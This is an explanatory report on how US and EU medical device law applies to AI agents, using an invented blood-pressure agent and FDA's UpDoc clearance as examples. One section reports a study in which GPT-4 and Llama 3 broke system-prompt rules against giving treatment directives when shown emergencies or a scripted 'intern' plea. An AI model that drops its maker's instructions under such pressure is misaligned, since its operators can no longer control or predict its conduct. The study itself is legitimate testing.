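# Can medical device rules handle general-purpose AI agents that browse the web and change over time?

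## What do medical device rules assume about software, and how do agents differ?

Medical devices are products that their makers intend for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. They range from elastic bandages to implants and include computer programs. A program counts as *software as a medical device* (SaMD) when it serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators, introduced the term in 2013. *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a page from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), distinguishes SaMD from software inside a device, such as the code in an infusion pump, and from software that manufacturers use to make or maintain devices.

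Most AI software that regulators have allowed onto the market does one job. HealthPNX detects a collapsed lung on a chest X-ray, for example, and Sepsis ImmunoScore uses figures from a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis. *The regulation of artificial intelligence in intensive care units* (Freyer, Mathias and colleagues, 2026) calls this narrow AI, which it defines as a system with one or very few tasks and one clearly defined purpose. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

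An AI agent is a different sort of product, in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as web search, access to records or ordering. It takes requests in ordinary language, and each step depends on the result of the last one. Regulators have begun to ask publicly how to handle such products. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, an August 2026 discussion paper, covers devices that run on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text, images or other content. FDA (2026) named agentic systems among the paper's subjects when announcing it. The paper is neither guidance nor policy, and FDA left open whether acting on it would require new legal powers.

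### Who regulates medical software

In the United States, a single agency, the FDA, sets the requirements for medical devices, decides which may be sold, and oversees them once they are on the market. Its authority comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act and covers only software functions that meet the Act's definition of a device. Congress narrowed that definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which excluded hospital administration software, general wellness software, electronic patient records, programs that only store or display certain data, and some software that advises health professionals.

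The European Union regulates medical devices under *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), usually called the Medical Device Regulation, and Europe has no counterpart to FDA that approves them. The maker assesses its own product, and above the lowest risk class, an independent organisation designated by a member state, called a notified body, checks the assessment. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains that for certain high-risk devices, the notified body must also consult an expert panel before issuing a certificate. Freyer and colleagues describe the American system as centralised and rule-based, and the European one as decentralised and principle-based.

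### From stated purpose to incident report

Makers go through much the same steps in the US and the EU, and the first is to say what the product is for. US law calls this the intended use, and EU law calls it the intended purpose. In US regulations, it means the objective intent of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling, which FDA can infer from the maker's claims, the product's design, or how the maker distributes it. IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) lists the elements of a good statement: the medical purpose, the disease, the patients, the users, the setting, the contraindications, the software's inputs and outputs, and where the output fits in the clinical workflow. IMDRF treats two identical programs with different intended contexts of use as two distinct devices.

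A device's intended purpose largely determines its risk class. The United States has three classes. Class I devices have minimal potential for harm, class II devices carry moderate risk, and class III devices sustain life, are implanted or could pose an unreasonable risk of illness or injury. The EU has four classes, which depend on a device's intended purpose and inherent risks, according to the European Commission (2025).

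Class and purpose determine how much evidence the maker must provide. For a program that reads X-rays, the evidence might be a test on several hundred stored images with known diagnoses. A riskier product may need a clinical study. The regulator or notified body then judges whether the evidence supports the stated purpose, and if it does, the product can go on sale.

From then on, the maker may sell only the product as reviewed. In the United States, a change generally requires a further submission to FDA, unless it falls within a predetermined change control plan, a list of planned modifications that FDA authorised along with the device. European makers handle changes through their own quality management systems, but substantial changes, such as those that affect the device's intended purpose or safety, go back to the notified body.

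The duties continue for as long as the product is in use. US makers of all three classes of device must report adverse events, register their establishments, list their products and run a quality system. European makers report serious incidents to national authorities.

### The routes to market

Some class I and most class II devices reach the American market through a premarket notification, called a **510(k)**. The maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, called the predicate. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* lists intended use, technological characteristics and, where needed, performance testing as the points of comparison. The content of a 510(k) varies considerably by product type; FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* mentions scientific, non-clinical and clinical data "as appropriate". FDA is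 said to *clear* a device that comes through this route. Most AI-enabled devices have come to market this way.

A maker with no existing device to compare its product to can file a **De Novo** request if the product's risk is low or moderate. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, general controls, alone or with special controls, must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. General controls are duties common to all devices, such as registration and incident reporting, while special controls are requirements FDA writes for one type of device. Once FDA grants the request, later makers can cite the new device as their predicate.

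**Premarket approval** (PMA) is the route for class III devices and the most demanding of the three. The maker must submit valid scientific evidence, including clinical evidence, that the device itself is safe and effective for its intended use. Comparison with a predicate is not enough. Devices that pass are called *approved*.

In Europe, the process ends when the maker itself puts the **CE mark** on the product. *Medical devices*, a page from the Austrian regulator BASG, lists the earlier steps. The maker defines the intended purpose, works out the risk class, meets the general safety and performance requirements and follows a conformity assessment procedure suited to the class. For higher classes, it must bring in a notified body. It then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the mark, declaring that the device meets every applicable requirement.

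### How an agent is built

An agent is built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can serve many different products. FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for the agency's digital health advisers, explains how these models work. Developers train them on datasets so large that nobody can know everything the data contain. The model derives relationships between words, pixels or other elements of the data, and its output is a prediction based on those relationships. The same foundation model could be used in a product that identifies tumour tissue on a biopsy image and in a chatbot that discusses the pathology report. The company that sells the medical product usually did not make the model.

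By itself a language model takes in text and gives back text. Five further parts turn it into an agent.

The *instructions* are text written by the product's maker and sent to the model with every request. They set out the job, the limits, the tone and when to hand over to a person. The maker can change how the whole product behaves by rewriting one sentence, without changing the model or the program code.

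*Retrieval* finds relevant passages in a patient's record, a library of guidelines or the web, and adds them to the model's input. This gives the model facts that were not in its training data, but it also makes the answer depend on what the search finds.

*Memory* keeps information from one step to the next, or from one month to the next. Without it, an agent would repeatedly have to rediscover that a patient had stopped a drug because of a cough.

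*Tools* are functions that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, such as the name of a database and a patient number, and the surrounding program carries it out. The model itself only writes text, so what it can do depends on the tools that the maker has connected to it.

The program connects these parts in a *loop*. It sends the model the goal, the instructions, a list of the tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns a tool call or a final answer. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit the maker set. Most products also have guardrails, which are filters that block certain inputs or outputs.

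Researchers who review this field identify agents mainly by what is built around the model, rather than by how a product is labeled. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four properties: steps whose results influence later steps, calls to outside tools or databases, memory across steps, or several modules with delegated roles. Putting a medical question to a language model did not qualify on its own. One of the survey's examples is the Personal Health Agent, which works on data from wearable sensors. When a user asks "Am I getting more fit recently?", it carries out a sequence of steps that nobody programmed for that question: it filters the last three months of activity, computes the average running speed for each week and fits a regression line to find the trend.

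In medical imaging, a model that handles both pictures and text can look at a scan and write a report. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent built on the same model may also outline the lesion using a separate program, fetch the patient's history, look up clinical guidance and combine the results.

### The blood-pressure agent

From here on, this report uses an invented product as its running example. Its details are chosen to resemble systems that a company could build today.

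The blood-pressure agent helps adults with high blood pressure and the clinics that look after them. Its maker is a small company that rents a foundation model from a much larger company. The agent has twelve tools. Four read diagnoses, medicines and allergies, laboratory results, and past notes from the patient's record. A fifth collects readings from the patient's cuff at home, and two more search the web and open web pages. The remaining five check drug interactions, calculate kidney function, restart the agent on a chosen date, message the patient, and draft medication changes for a clinician to sign or reject.

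Suppose a patient's home readings have averaged 152/94 for two weeks. The model requests the readings, then the medication list, which shows 10 milligrams a day of lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. It requests the latest potassium and kidney results because lisinopril can affect both. It searches the web for current treatment guidance and opens one of the pages. It messages the patient to ask about missed doses, and the patient reports none. The agent then drafts a proposal to raise the dose to 20 milligrams, with its reasons, and the clinician finds it in the morning's queue. If the patient had replied differently, or if it had been a different patient, the agent might have called different tools in a different order.

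A later version has the same twelve tools, except that the last one sends the order straight to the pharmacy instead of showing the clinician a draft.

### Variation and change

People often say that products like this "change all the time", a phrase that covers three things with different causes and remedies.

One difference is that an agent's output can vary. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program usually picks at random according to those probabilities instead of always taking the most likely piece. The same version of the agent can therefore answer the same question in different words, and sometimes with different advice. These differences can build up as an agent works. A slightly different search phrase can bring up another web page, and the agent may base its proposed dose on that page. FDA observes that makers can intend a generative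 product to give variable outputs for the same inputs.

Other changes come from the maker. The blood-pressure company might rewrite its instructions, change how its agent searches the record, tighten a guardrail or redesign the screen where clinicians see proposals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary of the August paper, lists the parts that can change as the underlying model, prompts (the instructions), retrieval strategies, guardrails, orchestration logic (the loop) and user interface. The maker knows when and why it makes its own changes, and it can test them before release.

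Outside changes can affect an agent without any decision by its maker. The company that supplies the model may update it, a medical society may revise the web page that the agent usually opens, or a website may disappear. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), which describes the same paper, distinguishes updates by an outside model developer from updates and retraining by the device's maker, and notes that FDA asked how makers should detect the outside updates.

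The blood-pressure company can't tell from a single odd answer which of these caused it, but repeating a test can help. If the company freezes every part of the agent and runs one test case fifty times, the spread of proposals is varied output. If the spread changes on the day of a new release, the release is the likely cause, and if it changes in a week when the company released nothing, something outside the company has changed.

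IMDRF sorts software changes by whether the device (through self-learning), the user or the manufacturer controls them. An update that a model supplier pushes through on its own schedule fits none of these categories. If the supplier instead keeps old versions available and the device maker chooses when to switch, the update becomes an ordinary manufacturer's change, so the classification depends largely on the contract between the two companies.

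### Five assumptions

The steps from stated purpose to incident report suit a program that looks for collapsed lungs because that program meets certain assumptions. No statute lists these assumptions, but regulators' own documents make them fairly clear.

Medical device rules assume that software has a bounded purpose. IMDRF advises makers to write specific purpose statements and avoid "excessively general and/or open-ended language". Risk class, evidence and the comparison with a predicate all start from this statement, and FDA acknowledges that it may struggle to classify a generative device whose intended use is not well defined. The X-ray program's purpose is easy to bound by the images it reads, the finding it looks for and the people who use it.

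A human usually checks the software's output before it affects a patient, though the law does not require this of every device. On IMDRF's scale of autonomy, a non-autonomous product helps a user who makes the decision. A supervised product acts without approval while a user watches and can stop it. A conditionally autonomous product acts alone in some circumstances, for instance by filtering out normal scans and sending abnormal ones to a clinician. The most autonomous software acts with no user involved. Such devices exist, and IMDRF's examples include software that sets a patient's background insulin from glucose monitor readings. The maker states the degree of autonomy in advance, as part of the device's description.

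Medical device rules assume that testers can cover the range of a program's behaviour. Testers traditionally run the software on a representative sample of inputs, compare the outputs with the right answers and infer how it will do on the rest. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency developed this method for what it calls "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs".

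Medical device rules assume that software stays largely the same after it is assessed. According to the Congressional Research Service, US regulation is based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to remain largely unchanged while in use. The FDA calls an AI model that keeps learning after release "unlocked", and as of November 2024 it had not authorised any device with such a model. The European practice of sending substantial changes back to the notified body also assumes a settled version against which to measure them.

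Both systems assume that the maker controls the device's parts, and they place their duties on a single company, the one whose name is on the product. BASG calls the manufacturer "solely responsible" for the device, its design and its properties, and this doesn't change when components are bought in. FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software, which FDA cited again in its 2024 briefing on generative AI, acknowledges that a maker who uses such software generally gives up control over the software's life cycle, but still holds the maker responsible for the device's continued safe and effective performance.

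## When does a general-purpose agent count as a medical device?

Device rules apply only to medical devices, so a company that builds an agent must first determine whether the agent is one. In both the United States and the European Union, the answer depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do, which is hard to establish for an agent that helps with both blood-pressure problems and train timetables.

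### Intent in US law

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the intended uses that make a product a device include diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The definition contains no test of ability. A kitchen knife can open an abscess, but it isn't a surgical instrument because nobody sells it for that purpose. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for its outside advisers, places generative AI products on a spectrum, from those that are not devices to those on which the agency focuses its oversight.

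Under 21 CFR 801.4, evidence of a product's intended use includes its labels, advertisements, design and distribution, and anything the maker's representatives say or write (eCFR, *Meaning of intended uses*, 2021). Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use* (2021), a law firm's commentary, also lists internal company documents and claims that never reached the public. FDA can therefore weigh a notice that a product is "not for diagnosis" against the other evidence.

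The regulation allows FDA to infer intent when a maker knows that people use its product for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises. But in 2021 FDA added that it would not treat a firm as intending a new use solely because the firm knew that health care providers were using its device that way. Ropes & Gray (2021) attribute this limit to manufacturers' long-standing objection that merely knowing about "off-label" use, meaning use outside the authorised purpose, should not expose them to criminal liability. Doctors may generally use medical products off-label, and doing so is sometimes the standard of care. FDA may still consider a firm's knowledge together with other evidence, according to the Washington Legal Foundation's *The FDA's Intended Use Regulations Should Not Restrict Actions* (2022).

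This limit protects only devices that FDA has already authorised or exempted from premarket notification, and it concerns use by health care providers. A chat assistant that FDA has neither authorised nor exempted, and whose users are patients, meets neither condition. For such an assistant, the wording leaves open whether the seller's knowledge alone could be enough. FDA had easier evidence in July 2025, when its warning letter to the wearables company WHOOP cited the company's own descriptions of daily blood-pressure estimates and "medical grade" insights, according to the National Law Review.

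### Intent in EU law

Article 2(12) of the Medical Device Regulation ties the intended purpose more closely to the maker's own words. It lists the label, the instructions for use, promotional and sales material or statements, and the maker's clinical evaluation, but not product design or customers' habits. Regulators read "promotional" broadly, however. *AI in imaging* (Hill, 2024) counts websites and social media posts as promotional material. Under the regulation's preamble, general-purpose software is not a device even when people use it in a health care setting, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

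The leading court case is *Snitem* (C-329/16), which the EU Court of Justice decided in 2017 under the directive that preceded today's regulation. France required a national certificate for software that helps doctors prescribe, and Philips objected that its hospital program already carried the CE mark as a medical device. The court held that a function is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses, even though the software never touches the body. A program that only displays the contraindications printed in a drug's leaflet is not a medical device. If a product combines both kinds of function, only the medical modules are devices.

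The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national authorities agree on guidance, follows the same approach in its document on when software qualifies as a medical device (MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025). Software qualifies if it does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and has a medical purpose of its own.

American law also works function by function, so one product can contain some functions that are devices and others that are not. This suits a conventional hospital program, which has separate code for checking drug interactions and scheduling appointments. In an agent, the same model does both jobs, following the same instructions, and a single conversation can move from one to the other, so there may be no separate medical module for a notified body to assess.

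### Selling the agent as an adviser to doctors

If the company behind the blood-pressure agent sells it to clinics as an advisory tool, the agent is a medical device in the EU. It uses the patient's potassium level, kidney results and current medicines to propose a dose, which is very close to what the court described in *Snitem*. EU law has no general exemption for software that advises professionals.

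In the United States, a 2016 exclusion takes some clinical decision support software out of the device definition. A software function qualifies only if it meets all four of the exclusion's criteria. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. FDA issued this guidance on 6 January and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction.

Under the first criterion, the function must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment that measures the body. FDA takes "pattern" to mean repeated measurements. A continuous glucose monitor produces a pattern, while a single blood-pressure result is ordinary medical information. Two weeks of home readings fall between the two, but FDA's examples suggest that the agent would pass. One example is a program that predicts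 heart-failure admissions from daily figures such as heart rate and blood pressure. FDA calls it a device because it fails the third and fourth criteria, and tells readers to assume that an example meets any criterion it isn't listed as failing, which here includes the first. A program that analyses *hourly* pulse and oxygen readings fails the first criterion, so a company that wanted to stay outside the rules would have a reason to collect fewer readings.

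Under the second criterion, the function must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. General information must be independently verified and reliable, and must not omit anything important. Web browsing makes this standard hard to meet. In one of FDA's examples, software remains a device because it bases a specific diagnostic recommendation on sources that cannot be verified as well understood and accepted. A cardiology society's guideline would meet the standard but a supplement seller's blog would not, and which one the agent opens may depend on how a search engine ranks them. The company could restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, but that would make it less general.

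The third criterion requires that the function support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment. In its 2022 guidance, FDA took this to mean that software had to offer a list of options. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the objection that developers had to invent choices even where clinical guidelines pointed to one best treatment. Since January 2026, FDA has accepted a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. This is a policy of enforcement discretion, under which FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements but hasn't declared that they don't apply, so a later FDA could reverse it without any change in the law.

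The change matters for language models because they are good at turning a patient's notes into one written conclusion. FDA's examples now include software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation for a professional to revise. In *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, Carey quotes Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who said FDA would previously have regulated this function and the new position "opens the door for many LLM use cases". Software that analyses the image itself is still a device.

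The blood-pressure agent's patient takes 10 milligrams of lisinopril and still averages 152/94. A clinician could reasonably raise the dose or add a second drug, so the concession doesn't cover the agent if it proposes only 20 milligrams. If the agent instead listed both options with the higher dose first, it would satisfy the third criterion, because FDA accepts prioritised lists. The two versions would use the same model and data and prefer the same treatment, differing only in how they present the answer.

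The fourth criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for the recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional doesn't have time for the review. FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to trust automated suggestions too much, as a reason for its interpretation. It recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm and what data they relied on, and that the output flag missing patient information.

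An agent can support part of a clinician's independent review well by showing each reading, laboratory result and web page it used. Describing how the model was developed is harder for a company that rents its model and cannot inspect the training data. FDA treats one mammography follow-up program as a device partly because its labelling omits details of how the development and validation cases were distributed. Makers may enable independent review in other ways, but FDA has not explained what would be enough for a foundation model.

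The agent also sends messages to patients, but the exclusion covers only advice to professionals. FDA says software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the device definition. A message that only asks about missed doses is probably not a problem, because it recommends nothing. But the patient may write back to ask whether to take two tablets tonight, and if the agent answers, the exclusion no longer applies. A much simpler product would carry less regulatory risk. FDA's list of functions that are not devices includes software that matches a patient's diagnosis to current treatment guidelines for hypertension and shows those guidelines to a professional.

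### Selling it as a manager of treatment

If the company instead advertises a service that manages patients' blood pressure between appointments, both systems would almost certainly classify the agent as a device, because its maker has declared that it treats a disease. The American exclusion doesn't apply, because the agent now directs treatment or advises the patient, and in the version that sends orders straight to the pharmacy, no clinician reviews them.

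The company might then try to call the product a wellness service. The 2016 exclusion for wellness software applies only if the software is unrelated to disease. Under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), also issued on 6 January, the agency does not intend to examine whether low-risk wellness products are devices. Unlike the exclusion, this policy covers some products that refer to a disease, as long as they promote choices widely accepted as helping people avoid the disease or live well with it. One example is a calorie tracker whose maker claims that a healthy weight may help people live with high blood pressure.

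The new guidance also reversed FDA's position on blood-pressure readings. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that in mid-2025 the agency maintained that products that estimate blood pressure are devices because blood pressure is so closely associated with hypertension. FDA now accepts non-invasive estimates for purely wellness uses, provided the product does not guide specific medical action, refer to diagnostic thresholds or supply figures for medication dosing. The product may suggest that seeing a health professional could help, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

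The blood-pressure agent cannot meet these conditions because it is designed to propose doses. Even a modest wellness coach built on a language model might have trouble meeting them. Its maker can keep the word "hypertension" out of every advertisement, but a user will eventually enter a reading of 152/94 and ask whether it is bad. A useful answer would name the condition and the threshold, which a wellness product has to avoid mentioning.

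### Selling it as a general assistant

A third possibility is to market the agent as an assistant for everyday life, with "not medical advice" printed under the chat window. That notice probably isn't enough to keep the blood-pressure agent from counting as a medical device. The agent has a drug-interaction checker, a kidney-function calculator and a link to a blood-pressure cuff, and under the American regulation these design features are evidence of intent. The notice carries more weight in the EU, where the maker's words define the purpose. But the company also has to describe the agent's tools somewhere, and a product page that offers a kidney-function calculator is part of the maker's words too.

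Large consumer assistants are in a stronger position because little of their design is specifically medical. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to help people understand test results and prepare for appointments, using health records they upload. The company describes it as supporting medical care and "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026), a post by Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, argues that the health version of ChatGPT is a medical device regardless. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely bring health questions to ChatGPT, and Martin and Peile expect many to use the health version in place of a doctor's visit. They treat the lack of guardrails against this as part of the product's design, and so as evidence of what OpenAI intends. The argument from known use fits the wording of the regulation,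 but the argument from missing guardrails is weaker because it would make the seller of almost any general tool responsible for every use it failed to block. The strongest evidence against OpenAI is that it chose to build a product that takes in a person's medical records and adapts its answers to them.

FDA has shown little interest in regulating general-purpose chatbots as medical devices. In January 2026 its then commissioner, Martin Makary, told Fox News that "we're not going to outrun that lion" when something simply provides information, as ChatGPT or Google does. He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns, Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported. In September, MedTech Dive described commercial chatbots as outside FDA's purview. That fairly describes current practice, but FDA has not set out a legal test that would exclude them. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly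 Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the August paper avoids this threshold question. FDA noted only that some agentic systems may fall outside device regulation and that others could qualify as devices, depending on what they do.

Companies have adjusted to the uncertainty. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to tasks such as administration. In 2024 Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added a generative feature to its over-the-counter products. The feature analyses users' data and gives personal wellness recommendations, and Dexcom said it needed no premarket submission.

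Limiting a conversation is harder than limiting a feature. A chat can begin with general information and become more directive, a possibility that FDA raised in August, according to Arnold & Porter. For example, the first answer might explain what lisinopril does and the tenth might tell that particular user to take more of it, with the same notice under both.

### Can instructions keep a model out of device territory?

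A maker can also write the boundary into the agent's instructions. In *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2024) tested whether that works, using the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3. They first prompted each model to act as a decision support tool that lacked FDA authorisation and was used in a doctor's office. The prompt, based on FDA language, instructed the model to support professionals' judgment without replacing it and warned it against giving specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in urgent cases.

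The researchers then made three requests in each of five specialties. The first was about preventive care. The second described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis, stroke or opioid overdose. The third was a scripted plea from a user claiming to be an intern who didn't know what to do. They ran every sequence five times, which gave 25 responses per model to each kind of request.

| Request | GPT-4 responses that broke the rules | Llama 3 responses that broke the rules |
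|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Plea from an "intern" | 80% | 36% |

The zeros for preventive care describe only the final text. Llama 3 at first produced device-like advice in one of five family-medicine runs and three of five psychiatry runs, then quickly replaced it with a refusal. That looks like a filter applied after the model had written its output. If so, the filter blocked advice that the instructions had failed to prevent. The plea, which the researchers intended as a way of breaking the rules, was less effective than describing an emergency.

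Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin as Llama 3's recommendation for anaphylaxis and for opioid overdose, and aspirin treats neither. GPT-4's advice for anaphylaxis was to call emergency services and give epinephrine, which is what a bystander should do. This advice was useful but broke the model's regulatory instructions, and a response that followed them would have been worse for the patient.

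The study, *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in March 2025. Newer models have long since replaced the two it tested, so its percentages are a poor guide to products on sale in late 2026. FDA's concession on single recommendations wouldn't cover the emergency answers, because time-critical advice still fails the fourth criterion. The study counted outputs, but device status depends on intent, so one stray answer doesn't turn a product into a device. However, a company that has seen such results for its own product and keeps relying on the same instructions will find it harder to claim that those instructions define the product's purpose.

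### Purpose, capability and function

Critics of the current rules reasonably object that they give sellers of general-purpose assistants an incentive to disclaim medical use. A company that sold an X-ray program and disclaimed any diagnostic purpose would have nothing left to sell, so its stated purpose is informative. The seller of a general assistant loses very little by disclaiming medical use, because the product works just as well for customers who ignore the notice. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* reports that general-purpose models come with statements that people should not use them for clinical decisions, while the public increasingly uses them for health decisions. A small company that honestly describes its blood-pressure agent is subject to full device regulation, while a much larger company with a more capable product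 may be subject to none.

The difficulty continues even after a maker declares a medical purpose. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a model adapted to one medical task conflict with the EU's established approach to risk management. The maker is supposed to define and estimate the product's risks, but the product can still do many things unrelated to the declared task.

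Regulators could instead classify by capability, so that anything able to diagnose or recommend treatment is a device. The usual objection is that this would cover search engines and medical textbooks, since a search engine can lead a person to a diagnosis and a pharmacology textbook lists doses. *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Kim, 2026) cites an unpublished U.S. federal ruling from 1982 that items which only transfer information are not devices. A capability test would also cover the foundation model itself and every product built on it, including an airline's booking assistant that can answer questions about lisinopril. A seller's product could become a medical device overnight because the supplier had improved the model.

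Kim argues that AI does not belong in the device category at all, because Congress wrote the device rules for physical objects. Kim instead proposes regulating medical AI as a drug or setting up a new FDA centre for it. Under either option, regulators would still have to decide which AI counts as medical.

A randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, which JUCM summarised, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them to choose what to do. Those who used a language model made no better decisions than those who used traditional sources such as web searches, even though the models assessed the scenarios accurately when tested alone. This makes it harder to justify regulating chatbots while exempting search engines on grounds of benefit or harm to users. It also weakens the case for using a model's capability to decide whether it counts as a medical device, because the models' performance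 alone poorly predicted how well people did with them.

*Snitem* identifies one point where the textbook comparison fails. A textbook contains the same doses for every reader, but the blood-pressure agent takes one patient's readings, kidney function and medicines, keeps them in memory, and returns with a proposal for that patient. Its maker had to build the connections that make this possible. A test based on what the maker has deliberately built would leave an ordinary chat window outside the rules and bring in most products that connect to medical records and recommend treatment from them. Such a test seems better than one based on the seller's description or the model's raw ability. In the United States, FDA could adopt much of it without new legislation, because design already counts as evidence of intent.

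A test based on intended purpose can miss general-purpose agents that do medical work. An agent that can operate a web browser can log in to a patient portal at its user's request, read the latest potassium result, look up a guideline and recommend a dose, even though its maker built only a browser tool with no medical integrations. The only evidence of a medical purpose would be how customers use the product. The EU definition does not count such use, and US law does not clearly accept it as sufficient on its own.

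## Which language-model products have regulators let through, and on what terms?

A company that accepts that its agent is a medical device still needs permission to sell it. The closest American precedent is UpDoc, a diabetes app from a Californian company of the same name. FDA cleared the app on 23 December 2025. Patients talk to it by voice or text, and it tells them how much insulin to take.

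### How UpDoc works

FDA (2025) published its clearance letter for UpDoc with the company's summary of its 510(k) submission. UpDoc's stated purpose is "medication management" for adults with type 2 diabetes, but it manages only insulin. Patients need a prescription to use it.

Clinicians make most of the medical decisions in advance. They use a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range for blood glucose and the algorithm for adjusting the dose. They also decide what happens if glucose goes too low or too high or if certain symptoms appear. Unless the clinician specifies otherwise, a single adjustment can't change the dose by more than 20%.

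The patient then reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and the insulin actually taken. They can type these in or tell the "UpDoc Agent", and a glucose meter can also send readings directly. Suppose a clinician has prescribed 20 units a night, with a rule that adds 2 units if the morning readings stay above target. After several high readings, the software tells the patient to take 22.

UpDoc's limits are clearest when a patient reports a symptom. If the clinician's plan covers the symptom, the software follows the plan, which may mean changing the dose or locking. If it doesn't, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, whereas a general-purpose agent would start investigating.

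UpDoc's predicate was d-Nav, Hygieia's insulin dose calculator. Caffrey (2019) reported the clearance of its phone version in *FDA Clears Phone App for d-Nav Insulin Guidance Service*. Like UpDoc, d-Nav calculates the next dose from glucose readings and a clinician's prescription, but patients enter their data on a keypad. UpDoc listed its voice and chat interfaces, symptom reports and locking as the main differences, and FDA accepted that the two products were substantially equivalent.

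Both fall under a regulation for a "predictive pulmonary-function value calculator", a category named after software for estimating lung function. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), an analysis by a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearances, points out that the regulation only describes a calculator that uses empirical equations and puts it in class II. It lacks the detailed special controls that FDA often writes for newer device types, so UpDoc reached the market under a rule that contains nothing specific to language models.

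For the submission, the company tested the software and its cybersecurity and studied whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely, but it did no clinical testing. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* found this evidence sufficient. Innolitics traces the product's origins to a randomised trial at Stanford, in which patients managed their insulin with voice-based conversational AI. That trial finished in December 2022, before OpenAI released GPT-4, so it can't show how well a product built on GPT-4 or later models works.

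FDA also authorised a predetermined change control plan. UpDoc may adjust default settings and symptom definitions, add insulins and dosing features, redesign screens and accept data from new sources, provided each change passes tests set in advance. Every change must keep the dosing logic deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. The plan has no category for replacing the language model. UpDoc must assess whether any change outside the plan needs a new submission.

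### What the language model does

Neither FDA document mentions AI or a language model. They describe "conversational data collection", which much older voice software could also do. The claim that UpDoc contains a language model comes from the company, which announced on 25 June that FDA had cleared the first SaMD to use "patient-facing large language models" (UpDoc, 2026). Innolitics cites a 2024 news report that the company's technology used several models, including GPT-4 and Google's MedLM, but the public FDA record does not identify the model in the cleared version.

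Innolitics infers from the FDA documents and the company's patents that the model turns conversation into structured entries, fixed code computes the dose, and the model tells the patient the result. *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, describes the same arrangement. The requirement for deterministic dosing supports this reading.

On this reading, the model can't invent a dose, but it can still cause a wrong one. If a patient says "fifteen" and the model records "fifty", the protocol will calculate correctly from the wrong number. If a patient mentions blurred vision and the model doesn't log it as a symptom, the software won't lock. FDA concluded from the usability studies that people could perform the critical tasks safely, but the public summaries don't report how often the model misunderstood or failed to record what patients said.

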